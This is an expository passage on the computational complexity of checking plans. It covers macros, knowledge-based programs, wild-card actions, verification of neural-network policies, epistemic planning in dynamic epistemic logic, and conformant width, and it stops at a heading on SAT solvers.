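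Nebel and Bäckström suggest stricter tests that a validator can run quickly on such plans, though the tests reject some valid ones. A validator could accept a plan only if each step has the same conditional effects in every order, but that is still hard to decide. They therefore also require that, for every effect that doesn't occur, at least one of its conditions can never hold when the step is taken. The original version of *retire* would pass this test if *copy* always came first and nothing later removed the copy.

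### Plans built from repeated parts

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A validator that simulated a billion moves per second would need more than 580 years to check it.

Macros make the plan much shorter. A macro is a named sequence of actions and other macros. "Move 64 discs from A to C" can stand for "move 63 discs from A to B, move disc 64 from A to C, move 63 discs from B to C". Each stack size needs six macros, one for each choice of starting peg and target peg, so 384 short definitions are enough for the whole plan.

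If no action has a conditional effect, the validator can treat each macro as a single action with its own precondition and effects, without expanding it. For example, "Move two discs from A to C" requires both discs to be on A and puts both on C. The validator summarizes each macro once in this way, starting with the smallest stacks, and reuses the summary wherever the macro appears. It therefore needs only 384 summaries to check all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves.

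Conditional effects remove this advantage too. Suppose the first macro performs *step* twice, the second performs the first macro twice, and so on. Thirty definitions then stand for 2³⁰ steps of a Turing machine. Their effect depends on the entire tape, so there may be no short summary, and validating such plans is PSPACE-complete. Automaton plans are more flexible macros whose parts can take parameters and branch, so a validator may need a separate summary for every combination of parameters.

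### Plans that refer to what the agent knows

A knowledge-based program is a plan whose conditions refer to the agent's knowledge. Zanuttini and colleagues give the example of Minesweeper, a game in which a player has to clear every square that doesn't contain a hidden mine. Clicking a safe square reveals how many of its neighbours have mines. Their program has one loop:

- While you do not know that the board is cleared, go through the squares in order.
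- For each square, if you know that it has no mine, click it.

The program has one line per square when written out in full. On one board with four rows and three columns, the player knows there are two mines. The middle square of the second row shows a 1 and the middle square of the third row shows a 2, which leaves twelve possible layouts. Both mines must be next to the square showing 2, so the top row is safe. If clicking its left-hand square reveals a 1, only three layouts remain. The program clears the board in all twelve cases.

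An equivalent plan that branches on the revealed numbers needs a separate path wherever different numbers call for different clicks. The knowledge-based program is shorter because it leaves the player to work out, at each condition during the game, what follows from all the numbers so far. Zanuttini and colleagues show that finding the next action can require solving several satisfiability problems, although their number grows only logarithmically with input size.

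A knowledge-based program, which branches on what the agent knows, is harder to validate than a loop-free plan that branches on observations. For the loop-free plan, one failing run is a counterexample that a checker can replay quickly. For the knowledge-based program, the checker must also confirm that the agent would have followed that run. To evaluate a condition such as "if you know that this square is safe", the checker has to decide whether the square is safe in every state that fits the observations so far.

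Lang and Zanuttini prove that validating loop-free knowledge-based programs is Π₂-complete. The hardness proof in the later paper uses a program that observes variables x₁, …, xₚ but not y₁, …, y_q. If a given formula could be true as far as the agent knows, the program then performs an action that achieves the goal. The program is valid exactly when, for every assignment to the x variables, some assignment to the y variables makes the formula true. If the agent's knowledge is easy enough to track that a checker can evaluate each condition in polynomial time, validation is back in coNP.

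### A program that counts belief states

With loops, validating a knowledge-based program is EXPSPACE-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time method.

The reason is that a short program can run for a very long time. The earlier limit on the length of a run, s × 2ᵛ steps for a policy of size s with v variables, doesn't apply because a knowledge-based program can act differently the second time it reaches a state if the agent's knowledge has changed. With n variables there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 nonempty belief states, and Lang and Zanuttini construct a program that goes through all of these belief states.

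We can write a belief state as a row of bits, with one bit for each state and a 1 for each state the agent considers possible. The program moves from one row to the next with a Gray code, a way of counting that changes only one bit at a time. With two variables, the first four of the fifteen rows are as follows:

| Bits | States considered possible | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 11 | start |
| 0011 | 10, 11 | add 10 |
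| 0010 | 10 | remove 11 |
| 0110 | 01, 10 | add 01 |

To add a state, the program uses an action that either does nothing or puts the world in that state. The agent can't tell which happened, so it now considers the new state possible too. To remove a state, the program uses an action that turns that state into another one the agent already considers possible and leaves all other states alone. Conditions such as "if you know that this is not the current state" determine which bit to change next.

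The program counts 255 belief states for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. It needs 4n + 1 variables, including those it uses for bookkeeping, or 25 for n = 6. A looping policy with 25 variables and a hundred lines, but no knowledge conditions, can take at most about 3.4 billion steps if it terminates.

The agent observes nothing while the program runs, so it always follows the same sequence of actions. Written as a list, that sequence would be an ordinary conformant plan, and validating it would be in coNP. But even for n = 6, the list would be far too long to store.

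The hardness proof uses this program as a clock. A second program executes arbitrary actions from a conformant planning problem until that problem's goal is known to hold or time runs out. It fails if it reaches the goal and succeeds if time runs out. A conformant plan never needs to return to the same belief state, so the clock allows enough time for every plan worth trying. The second program is therefore valid exactly when the conformant problem has no plan, and deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

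A validator can check the plan by following one run at a time while storing the current belief state and a step counter. With thirty variables, the belief state and the counter each take roughly a billion bits, or about 130 megabytes. An ordinary computer has enough memory for this, but there are too many possible runs for it ever to check them all.

### When every easily executed plan is long

A reviewer could ask for an equivalent plan that branches only on observations. Zanuttini and colleagues show that such a plan may have to be exponentially longer.

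In one example, a formula over n variables is hidden from the agent. For n = 10, there are 960 possible clauses with three literals on different variables, and the agent can ask whether the formula contains each one. The agent can also set the variables but doesn't know their starting values. It must either make the formula true and declare it satisfiable, or correctly declare it unsatisfiable. The deadline leaves just enough time for 960 questions, ten settings and one declaration.

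A short knowledge-based program can do this. After the agent asks all the questions, the variables could still have any values, so the agent considers the formula possibly true if and only if it is satisfiable. If the agent considers the formula possibly true, it goes through the variables in order and sets each to true if the formula could still be true with that value, and otherwise to false.

Suppose that for every n there were a plan of polynomial size that solved the task and let the agent find each next action in polynomial time. Anyone with this plan could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by answering the agent's questions and waiting for its declaration. NP would then be contained in P/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time when given a fixed piece of advice of polynomial length for each input length. Most complexity theorists doubt that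 NP is contained in P/poly, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

This result depends on the deadline. With unlimited time, a short plan could try one assignment after another, but this might take exponentially many steps.

A table with a row for each belief state must be exponentially long even if the conjecture is false. Each possible formula leads to a different belief state once the agent has asked all its questions, so for n = 10 the table needs at least 2⁹⁶⁰ (about 10²⁸⁹) rows.

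The most compact plan is the planning problem itself, with the instruction to run a planner before each action. Zanuttini and colleagues point out that this makes carrying out the plan as hard as planning.

### Wild-card actions

A plan can also use meta-operators to leave gaps for the agent to fill in. A meta-operator stands for any sequence of actions with a given overall effect. In the earlier robot example, "go to room B" could stand for one action if the robot is in the hall, two if it is in room A, and none if it is already in room B.

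Behnke and Steinmetz study how hard it is to verify a wild card in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024). A wild card is valid if, in every state that the agent can reach from the start and that satisfies the precondition, some sequence of ordinary actions produces exactly the result described. For example, suppose a wild card describes a robot making a phone call from the hall, and the robot has to spend coins to do this. If the description omits the spent coins, the wild card is not valid, because the final state differs from the one described.

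Verifying wild cards is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because a verifier can go through the states one at a time, testing whether each is reachable and whether the promised result is reachable from it.

The hardness proof starts with any planning problem and adds an action that is available only once the goal holds. This action makes a new variable g true and all the others false. The wild card applies in the starting state, and its stated result is the state in which only g is true. The wild card is valid exactly when the original problem has a plan.

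Validating a one-step plan that consists of this wild card is therefore as hard as solving the original problem. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "resolve any errors that come up", can also leave the steps unspecified.

If the cost of reaching a state and the cost of the sequence that replaces the wild card are both polynomially bounded, verification is Π₂-complete, as is the manager's question about machine outages.

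Once someone has verified a wild card, validators can treat it like any other action in later plans. An organisation that uses "go to room B" thousands of times needs to do the hard check only once, as long as the domain model and starting state stay the same. A planner can also avoid the hard check by supplying the actual sequence of actions, which a validator can simulate, but the plan can then no longer reach room B by a different route.

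### Learned policies

A neural network can also serve as a policy. It takes the current state, encoded as a list of numbers, and calculates a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Training produces the network's weights, and a reader usually cannot tell from them why one action scores higher than another.

Much of the work on checking these policies concerns single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification. Its example is a robot that must never choose to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. The verifier has to show that "forward" doesn't get the highest score for any reading within the allowed error. This check needs the network and the range of readings, but not a model of how the robot's surroundings respond.

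An exact method writes the network's calculation as constraints and adds one requiring the network to choose the unsafe action. Any solution a solver finds gives a reading that causes the failure. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the policy is safe at this step. In a common kind of network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, whichever is larger. Fifty such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but according to the survey, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

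Faster methods calculate bounds instead of exact values. Suppose two units both output the same number x, which is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other, so the result is always 0. A method that records only the range of each output can only place the result between −1 and 1. It may therefore reject a safe policy, much as a check that uses the list of known literals can reject a valid conformant plan. Linear relaxation avoids the error in this example by recording how each output depends on x.

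A policy can pass all these checks and still fail as a plan. A robot that never moves satisfies the rule about obstacles but doesn't reach its destination. To validate the whole policy, a checker has to combine the network with a domain model and follow their interaction over many steps.

Validating a policy written as a neural network is PSPACE-complete for factored models with yes/no variables, as it is for other looping policies. The hardness proof needs only a trivial network that always chooses *step*. If the agent must reach the goal within a step limit written in unary, a failing run is a short counterexample, so validation is in coNP. An exact solver can then use one copy of the network for each step, but a fifty-unit network over twenty steps already gives it a thousand units to handle.

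If the agent sees the complete state and can reach only a moderate number of states, a validator can check the plan without analysing the network. It runs the network once in each reachable state, records the chosen action in a table, and applies the closure and reachability tests described earlier. This works however large or obscure the network is, provided that it always chooses the same action in the same state. It doesn't work when the inputs, such as camera images, have too many possible values to list.

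### Asking for a plan that is easier to check

A reviewer can refuse wild cards and knowledge conditions and insist on a list of actions, a partially ordered plan without conditional effects, or a table of states. The planner then has to do more work. It has to replace each wild card with a sequence of actions, and instead of writing "if you know that this square is safe", it has to work out in advance which numbers would show that. If the agent carries out the new plan, the reviewer doesn't have to check that it is equivalent to the old one.

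The main disadvantage of the expanded form is its length. Lang and Zanuttini give the example of sending a plan from Earth to a rover on a distant planet when there is little time for communication. There might be time to send a short program but not its expanded form. Zanuttini and colleagues suggest that a robot could expand the program after receiving it, perhaps only for the next few steps or for certain branches. A reviewer could check such a partial expansion for unsafe or impossible actions, but could not use it to show that the plan will reach the goal.

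The expanded plan may also be harder for people to understand. "Click every square that you know is safe" gives the reason for each click, which is missing from a long list of branches for different numbers. Zanuttini and colleagues regard readability as one of the main advantages of knowledge-based programs, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it formally. A reviewer might therefore ask for both versions, read the short one to understand the strategy, and run a validator on the long one.

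A plan can sometimes be both short and easy to check. The macros for the Tower of Hanoi are shorter than the full list of moves and easier to check, because each part has a fixed precondition and a fixed effect. The ten server moves also become easier to check when *copied* is a precondition of *retire*. This change rules out retiring a machine before its records have been copied. The original model allowed that, but the data would be lost, so ruling it out does no harm for this goal. In other cases, an action may be useful because its effects vary with the circumstances, and a rule against conditional effects could then exclude the only plans that work.

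## Plans that depend on what other agents know

Most of the goals so far have been about facts, such as whether the company's records are safe, but goals can also be about what agents know. Suppose a bank wants to send Bob the code of a safe without Eve, who works in the same office, finding out what it is. A plan fails if Bob doesn't learn the code or if Eve does. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman collecting a parcel that contains her daughter's birthday present. She wants to get the parcel, to let her husband know she has it so that he doesn't make the same trip, and to keep this from her daughter.

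Knowledge can also be a precondition. A company might let two technicians switch to a new system only if each knows that the other is ready. Otherwise, even if both were ready, each would be acting on a guess about the other.

Researchers call planning with such goals and preconditions epistemic planning. A belief state records one agent's uncertainty about the facts. A validator for these plans must also track what each agent thinks the others know, what each thinks the others think about that, and so on.

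### Possible worlds and events

Many epistemic planners use dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a theory of how actions change what agents know. In DEL, an epistemic state has three parts:

- a set of possible worlds, each of which gives every variable a value, as a planning state does
- for each world and each agent, the agent's alternatives, which are the worlds the agent would consider possible if that world were the real one
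- the actual world.

An agent knows something in a world if it is true in every world the agent considers possible there. To check whether Eve knows that Bob knows the code, a validator looks at each world Eve considers possible and, for each of those, every world Bob considers possible there.

Suppose the code is 3, but as far as Bob and Eve know, it could also be 8. The epistemic state has two worlds, and in each of them, both agents consider both worlds possible.

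An event model describes an action in a similar way. It contains the events that might be taking place, each with a precondition and possibly effects. For each event, it also lists the events that each agent would consider possible. Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, distinguish actions by what the agents can observe, and three of their types are ways of giving Bob the code:

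- A public announcement has one event, "both hear that the code is 3", whose precondition is that the code is 3.
- A semi-private message has two events, "Bob reads 3" and "Bob reads 8". Bob can tell them apart. Eve sees him reading but can't tell which event it is.
- A private message has the events "Bob reads 3" and "nothing happens". Bob can tell them apart, but Eve always thinks that nothing is happening.

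### Working through a private message

The product update combines an epistemic state with an event model to give the epistemic state after the action. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e whose precondition holds in w. An agent in (w, e) considers (v, f) possible exactly when it considered world v possible in w and considers event f possible when e happens. The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the event that really happens. The facts in (w, e) are those of w, changed by any effects of e.

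A private message to Bob has two events. With two worlds, there are four possible pairs of a world and an event, but Bob can't read 3 in the world where the code is 8, so three remain. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) also uses a private message as an example.

| New world | Code | Bob's alternatives | Eve's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: code 3, Bob reads 3 (actual) | 3 | A | B, C |
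| B: code 3, nothing happens | 3 | B, C | B, C |
| C: code 8, nothing happens | 8 | B, C | B, C |

Suppose the goal is for Bob to know that the code is 3, for Eve not to know it, and for Eve to think that Bob doesn't know it either. The validator starts in world A:

1. Bob's only alternative is A, where the code is 3, so he knows the code.
2. One of Eve's alternatives is C, where the code is 8, so she doesn't know it.
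3. Eve's alternatives are B and C. In both, Bob considers both codes possible, so Eve thinks that he doesn't know the code.

The one-step plan is therefore valid. Eve's opinion about Bob is now false, so it is a belief rather than knowledge. Burigana and Fabiano explain that knowledge requires every world to be among its own alternatives, and A is not among Eve's alternatives. In DEL, the method of checking is the same for belief and knowledge.

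The public announcement would leave only the world in which the code is 3, so Eve would learn the code. The semi-private message would leave two worlds that Eve can't tell apart, so she would not know the code. But Bob would know it in both worlds, so Eve would know that he knew it. That plan achieves the first two parts of the goal and fails the third.

### Messages that may get lost

Each level of nesting can require another step in the plan. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues work through the coordinated attack problem, in which generals A and B must attack at the same time to win. A has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell B, but the enemy may capture the messenger. If the messenger arrives, B can send him back with a confirmation, A can confirm the confirmation, and so on.

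| Messages delivered | Worlds | What has just become true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A knows the plan to attack |
| 1 | 3 | B knows it |
| 2 | 4 | A knows that B knows it |
| 3 | 5 | B knows that A knows that B knows it |

If the goal is for A to know that B knows, a plan needs two messages to be valid. Common knowledge of the attack would require every statement of this kind to be true at once. No number of messages achieves this, because some chain of alternatives always leads to a world in which A has not decided to attack.

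The verdicts in the table hold for an observer who sees the messenger arrive, because the actual event in each message is a successful delivery. Burigana and Fabiano also define epistemic states from an agent's own viewpoint, where a goal must hold in every world the agent considers possible. From A's viewpoint, sending one messenger is not a valid plan for informing B, because A considers it possible that the messenger will be captured.

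### How the number of worlds grows

Each update can multiply the number of worlds by the number of events in that update. A twenty-step plan that starts with two worlds and has two events in each update can produce 2 × 2²⁰ = 2,097,152 worlds.

All these worlds may be necessary. Suppose someone secretly sets twenty switches, one after another, and Bob and Eve can't tell which way each one was set. Every combination of the code and the switch positions is then a separate world with different facts.

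In other cases, a validator can merge equivalent worlds. Two worlds are equivalent, or bisimilar, if the same facts hold in both and every alternative an agent has in one matches an equivalent alternative in the other. Suppose a visitor comes to the office twenty times, each time through the front or the back door, and nothing else in the model depends on which door the visitor uses. The updates again produce 2,097,152 worlds, but merging equivalent ones leaves the original two. Merging is safe because equivalent epistemic states satisfy the same goals and stay equivalent after any further action, as Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) note in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning (Preprint)*. They report that planners typically merge equivalent worlds after each update.

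Merging therefore keeps the number of worlds small when no goal or precondition could distinguish the new copies. Sometimes merging isn't necessary. Sending Bob the same private message twenty times produces 2²⁰ + 1 worlds, but only three can be reached from the actual world through the agents' alternatives, and the validator can discard the rest. In the coordinated attack problem, preconditions exclude so many pairs that twenty messages produce only 22 worlds. Public announcements never add worlds, so plans consisting only of public announcements take polynomial time to validate if the model lists the starting worlds.

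A validator can use the depth of nested knowledge in the goal to discard even more. "A knows that B knows" has depth two, so its truth depends only on worlds within two steps of the actual one. If the preconditions and effects mention only facts, the validator can cut the epistemic state down to that depth after every update. For the generals, it never has to keep more than three worlds, however many messages the plan contains. If the actions have conditions about knowledge, each condition reduces the remaining depth, so the validator has to start with a greater depth. The limit on depth doesn't help with the twenty switches, because all those worlds can be within one step of the actual one.

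### The proof of PSPACE-hardness

Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber prove that validating epistemic plans is PSPACE-hard, even if the plan is a fixed sequence, no action changes any fact, and all preconditions are about facts. The actions in their proof are also tree-shaped, which means the links from events to the agents' alternatives form a tree, except that the last event on a branch may link to itself.

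They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a formula such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …" is true, where the number of alternations between "every" and "there is" has no fixed limit. This is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The proof has three parts:

- The initial epistemic state is a chain of worlds, and the plan has one action for each variable.
- Action i splits the worlds at levels i to n of the chain into two copies, one for each value of xᵢ. After n actions, the worlds form a binary tree in which each of the 2ⁿ worlds at level n stands for one assignment. The actions can't change facts, so whether a path of a certain length leads on from that world shows whether a variable is true.
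- The goal begins with one statement about belief for each variable. "The agent believes that" refers to all alternatives and stands for "for every". "The agent considers it possible that" refers to at least one alternative and stands for "there is".

For example, the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from it" becomes the goal "the agent believes that it considers it possible that x₁ and x₂ differ". Each value of x₁ leads to one branch of the tree, and each branch has a world where x₂ has the other value, so the plan is valid. If we swap "believes" and "considers it possible", the goal requires a single value of x₁ that differs from both values of x₂, so the plan is invalid.

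The proof needs only one agent, but that agent can be wrong about its own beliefs. If agents always know what they know and what they don't, nested knowledge adds nothing unless it involves at least two agents.

Polynomial memory is also enough to validate these plans, a result that Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber credit to Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013). A world after k updates is a starting world followed by k events, so the validator can describe any of the 2,097,152 worlds in the earlier example with 21 bits, without building the final epistemic state. To decide whether Bob knows something, it goes through these descriptions one at a time, skipping any that are not among his alternatives or in which an event's precondition fails. It tests each precondition by applying the same procedure to a shorter list of events. It needs to store only one description per level of nesting. Validation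 is therefore PSPACE-complete, and the same procedure works if preconditions mention knowledge or actions change facts.

Validation stays PSPACE-complete for succinct models, which don't list the starting worlds, as long as the validator can quickly test whether one world is an alternative to another. The validator can describe each world by the values of its variables. Listing the states can make more difference to finding plans. Yu, Li and Wang (2016) show in *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* that deciding whether a conformant plan exists takes only polynomial memory if the model lists every state, but is EXPSPACE-complete if the model lists only variables.

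Succinct models make public announcements harder to check. If a formula describes the starting worlds, deciding whether Bob knows a fact after an announcement is coNP-complete, for the same reason that checking a conformant plan is.

### Joint plans

In the plans above, a fixed sequence determines who does what. In qualitative decentralised planning, each agent has its own plan and chooses actions based on its own observations. "Qualitative" means that the model lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities.

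Suppose Ann and Ben must both press a switch at noon if the load on a machine is low, and neither may press it if the load is high. Only Ann can see the load. If Ann presses only when the load is low, the joint plan fails at high load if Ben always presses and at low load if he never does. If Ann can first send Ben a reliable message about the load, he too can press only when it is low, and the joint plan works in both cases.

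Validation is coNP-complete, as it is for one agent, when the individual plans have no loops and each branches only on what its own agent has observed. The problem is in coNP because a checker can confirm that the plans fail by replaying them together along a single failing run.

Validation becomes PSPACE-complete if the agents can branch on what they know about each other's knowledge. The upper bound comes from the same procedure as before, which goes through the possible runs one at a time. To prove hardness, we can use one agent per variable of a formula. Agent i sees every variable except xᵢ, and all combinations of values are possible. "Agent i knows that …" then means that the statement holds for both values of xᵢ, and "agent i considers it possible that …" means that it holds for at least one.

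In the joint plan's only step, agent 1 makes the goal true if a certain condition holds. For the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from it", the condition is "agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers it possible that x₁ and x₂ differ". Longer formulas need more deeply nested conditions, and the plan is valid exactly when the formula is true. These agents make no mistakes about their own knowledge, so the hardness comes entirely from their reasoning about one another.

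Lang and Zanuttini showed that validating loop-free knowledge-based programs for a single agent is Π₂-complete, which is a lower complexity than in the multi-agent case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. With loops, validating a single agent's program is already EXPSPACE-complete, and validating a joint plan is at least as hard.

### Deciding whether a plan exists

In general, plan existence in DEL is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine whether a plan exists for every problem, however much time and memory it has. With a fixed set of variables, there are only finitely many states and belief states, so a search for an ordinary or conformant plan eventually runs out of new ones. But epistemic states can keep growing, as they do when the generals exchange messages. A program that validates all plans in order of length will find a valid plan if there is one,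 but otherwise it may run forever.

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), the plan existence problem is undecidable with only two agents, even if no action changes any fact. The survey by Bolander, Charrier and colleagues left open the case in which actions change no facts and their preconditions may mention knowledge but not knowledge about knowledge. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) proves that this case is undecidable too.

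Achilleos reduces from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. In that problem, each block has one string on the top and another on the bottom, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, gives the same string along the top as along the bottom. With the blocks 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, the sequence first, third, second, third gives 101110011 on both. In the planning problem, an epistemic state contains two chains of worlds, one for each string. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a block's two strings to the ends of the chains. In the second stage, each action removes one symbol from the end of each chain if the two symbols match. The plan reaches the goal if it removes every symbol.

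Checking a proposed sequence of blocks is easy, but finding one is hard because nobody knows when to stop searching. Similarly, no algorithm can calculate a limit on the length of the shortest plan from the size of the planning problem, since a planner could then decide whether a plan exists by trying every plan up to that limit. A bound on validation in terms of plan length therefore doesn't limit how long the plan will be.

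Restricting the actions makes plan existence decidable:

| Actions | Validating a plan | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements of facts | in P | NP-complete |
| Public or private, preconditions about facts, no facts change | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| As above, but facts may change depending on other facts | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Preconditions may mention knowledge | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

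In the third row, the known time limit for a goal with d levels of nesting is a tower of d + 1 exponentials.

The second row is much easier because the order of the actions doesn't matter and repeating an action eventually stops having any effect. Telling Bob the code privately twice has the same effect as telling him once. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber prove that the number of useful repetitions of a tree-shaped action is at most its number of branches. A planner therefore only has to choose how often to use each action and check the result, so for the problems in this row, finding a plan and checking one have the same complexity class.

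Restricting the agents can also make plan existence decidable. Achilleos notes that the problem is decidable for a single agent who always knows what it doesn't know. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) also looks for decidable cases by changing the logic that the agents' knowledge obeys.

### Recent planners and validators

The planner that Bolander, Burigana and Montali developed limits how deeply it reasons about knowledge. The version published in 2025 raises this limit one level at a time, so the plan it finds needs as little nested reasoning as possible. Validating such a plan may also take less computation, because the validator can cut the epistemic states down to the same depth.

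*Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a model in which agents use past observations to predict how values change, and can have nested beliefs about these predictions. Earlier models of this kind assume that a value stays the same while an agent isn't looking, unless the agent has evidence that it has changed. A validator that uses the new model could therefore give a different verdict on the same plan, for example if the goal depends on what Bob thinks a rising temperature is now.

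Until recently, epistemic planners often used their own input languages or none at all, which made it hard to compare them or check their plans with a common tool. Burigana and Fabiano designed a common language, EPDDL, for the International Planning Competition's first epistemic planning track in 2026. It includes libraries of action types, such as public announcements and private messages. If a model's library contains only public announcements and its starting worlds are few enough to list, validating any plan for that model takes polynomial time.

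The organisers of the International Epistemic Planning Competition provided a toolkit called plank, which includes a validator to test the plans that competing planners return. Their scoring rules rank a planner with more correct solutions above one that handles more problems but solves fewer of them correctly. Competitors submit a plan as a list of action names, without the epistemic states in between, so the validator must compute what each agent knows after each step.

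## Whether worst-case hardness predicts the difficulty of real plans

Validating a conformant plan is coNP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method is both fast and correct on every input. To conclude that nobody can reliably review real plans when the starting state is uncertain, we would also have to assume that these plans involve many unknown facts, that the facts interact as they do in the hardness proof, and that a reviewer needs the right verdict on every plan.

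A computer can validate a plan by brute force when few facts are unknown. Take a plan of a hundred steps with n variables, all initially unknown. One simulation takes about 300n operations, and there are 2ⁿ possible starting states. At a billion operations per second, simulating the plan from every starting state takes less than three hours for thirty variables, about five months for forty and more than 500 years for fifty. Models of real operations can easily have more than fifty unknown facts, and the difficulty of validating a plan then depends on how those facts interact.

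### Conformant width

Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, found a way to measure this interaction. For a fact L and an assumption t about the starting state, their planner uses a variable that means "if t was true at the start, L is true now". In a step called a merge, the planner concludes that L holds if at least one of a group of assumptions must have been true and L holds under each of them.

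In one example, a robot has to move an object to place 3, but the object may be at place 1 or place 2. *Pick* at a place picks up the object if it is there and the robot's hand is empty. If the robot is already holding the object, *pick* puts it down at that place instead.

| After | If the object started at 1 | If the object started at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at 1 | at 2 |
| *pick* at 1 | in hand | at 2 |
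| *drop* at 3 | at 3 | at 2 |
| *pick* at 2 | at 3 | in hand |
| *drop* at 3 | at 3 | at 3 |

The object ends up at place 3 under both assumptions, so a merge shows that the plan is valid. Without the first *drop*, a robot that found the object at place 1 is still holding it when it tries to pick at place 2. It puts the object down at place 2, and the plan fails.

With one unknown location, this is the same as simulating every starting state. The method saves work when there are several unknowns that don't affect one another. In the earlier example, any number of the hundred packages may contain bombs. Whether package 7 ends up safe depends only on whether it was armed, so a validator needs two assumptions per package, or 200 in total, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ starting states.

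The conformant width of a problem is roughly the number of separate uncertainties that a validator has to combine. For each precondition and each part of the goal, Palacios and Geffner identify the unknown facts that can affect it through the conditions of conditional effects, directly or through a chain of effects. Preconditions don't pass on uncertainty this way, because an agent may take an action only if its preconditions are certain to hold. Palacios and Geffner then look for the smallest set of statements, such as "the object is at place 1 or place 2" or "package 7 is armed or it isn't", whose alternatives together settle all the relevant uncertainty. The width is the size of the largest such set for any precondition or part of the goal.

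The packages have width 1. A problem has width 0 if the unknown facts make no difference to any precondition or goal, and the width cannot exceed the number of unknown facts. The number of cases grows exponentially with the width, but for any fixed width it grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Validation then takes polynomial time if the description of the starting states explicitly includes its own consequences. Palacios and Geffner note that most benchmarks meet this condition or can easily be changed to meet it.

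A small change in the model can greatly increase the width. Suppose a robot has to collect five objects from unknown squares of a four-by-four grid and put them in a bin. If it can carry any number of objects, the width is 1 and a validator needs 5 × 16 = 80 assumptions. If it can carry only one object at a time, whether its hand is empty at a given moment depends on where all the objects were. The width is then 5, and there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations of starting squares.

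Palacios and Geffner calculated the width of fifteen families of benchmark problems. Ten have width 1, whatever the size of the problem. They include delivering packages from unknown locations, locking the windows in a ring of rooms, and opening a safe by trying every combination. In two families the width equals the number of objects, as it does for the robot that can carry only one object. The other three, which involve stacking blocks, sorting numbers and adding binary numbers, have the maximum width.

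The plans in the coNP proof also have the maximum width if every variable in the formula appears both with and without "not", because the single goal then depends on all the unknown variables. Most of the benchmarks are structured very differently.

The same analysis can also identify a small set of critical starting states. If a plan works from all of these, it works from every possible starting state. Palacios and Geffner prove that problems of bounded width have a critical set of polynomial size. In the earlier example where random testing failed, each of thirty actions made the goal true if its corresponding variable was true, so a true variable could only help. A validator therefore has to test only the state in which all thirty variables are false, and the plan fails from that state.

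### Checks that sometimes reject good plans

A reviewer who can ask for a different plan may not need a check that recognises every valid one. The list of known literals described earlier is a check of this kind. Its general form is called the 0-approximation. After an action, it counts a literal as true in two cases:

- The action has an effect that makes the literal true, and all the conditions of that effect are known to hold.
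- The literal was already known to be true, and every effect that would make it false has at least one condition known to be false.

Each step takes polynomial time. The method is sound, so it never accepts an invalid plan, but it is incomplete and rejects some valid ones, such as the earlier plan to flush the toilet and then dunk a package that may be armed. Palacios and Geffner prove that the 0-approximation rejects no valid plans on problems of width 0.

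Son, Tu and colleagues (2005), in *Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints*, built two planners that use approximations of this type. The planners can start from several partial descriptions of the starting state and so reason by cases about some of the uncertainty. Each planner solved 37 of 39 test problems within half an hour. In the largest cleaning problem, any of 500 objects might be dirty, which allows 2⁵⁰⁰ starting states, and the faster planner found a 504-step plan in about four minutes. Both failures were on delivery problems, and Son and colleagues attribute them to the way their planners search for plans, not to the approximations.

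These successes show that in each of the 37 problems at least one valid plan passed the approximate check. They don't show how often the check would reject valid plans from another source, because the planners considered only plans that the check could confirm. That rejection rate matters less to a reviewer who can send a plan back than to one who must judge it as it stands.

Rewriting the model can make an approximate check more useful. In the sorting benchmark, a plan is a fixed series of comparisons and swaps that must put any input in order. The standard model records whether each entry is high or low. Palacios and Geffner replaced this with variables that record which of two entries is smaller. The width was still the maximum, but a planner that relied on the 0-approximation could now solve problems with up to twenty entries. Two other planners given the same rewritten model solved problems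 with at most three. So even width can overstate how hard it is to confirm a suitable plan.

Sound but incomplete checks are still in use. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a plan only if every precondition is an established fact or follows from established facts by a fixed set of sound rules. The rules may be incomplete, so the verifier may reject a plan that would have worked.

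### Checking plans with SAT solvers

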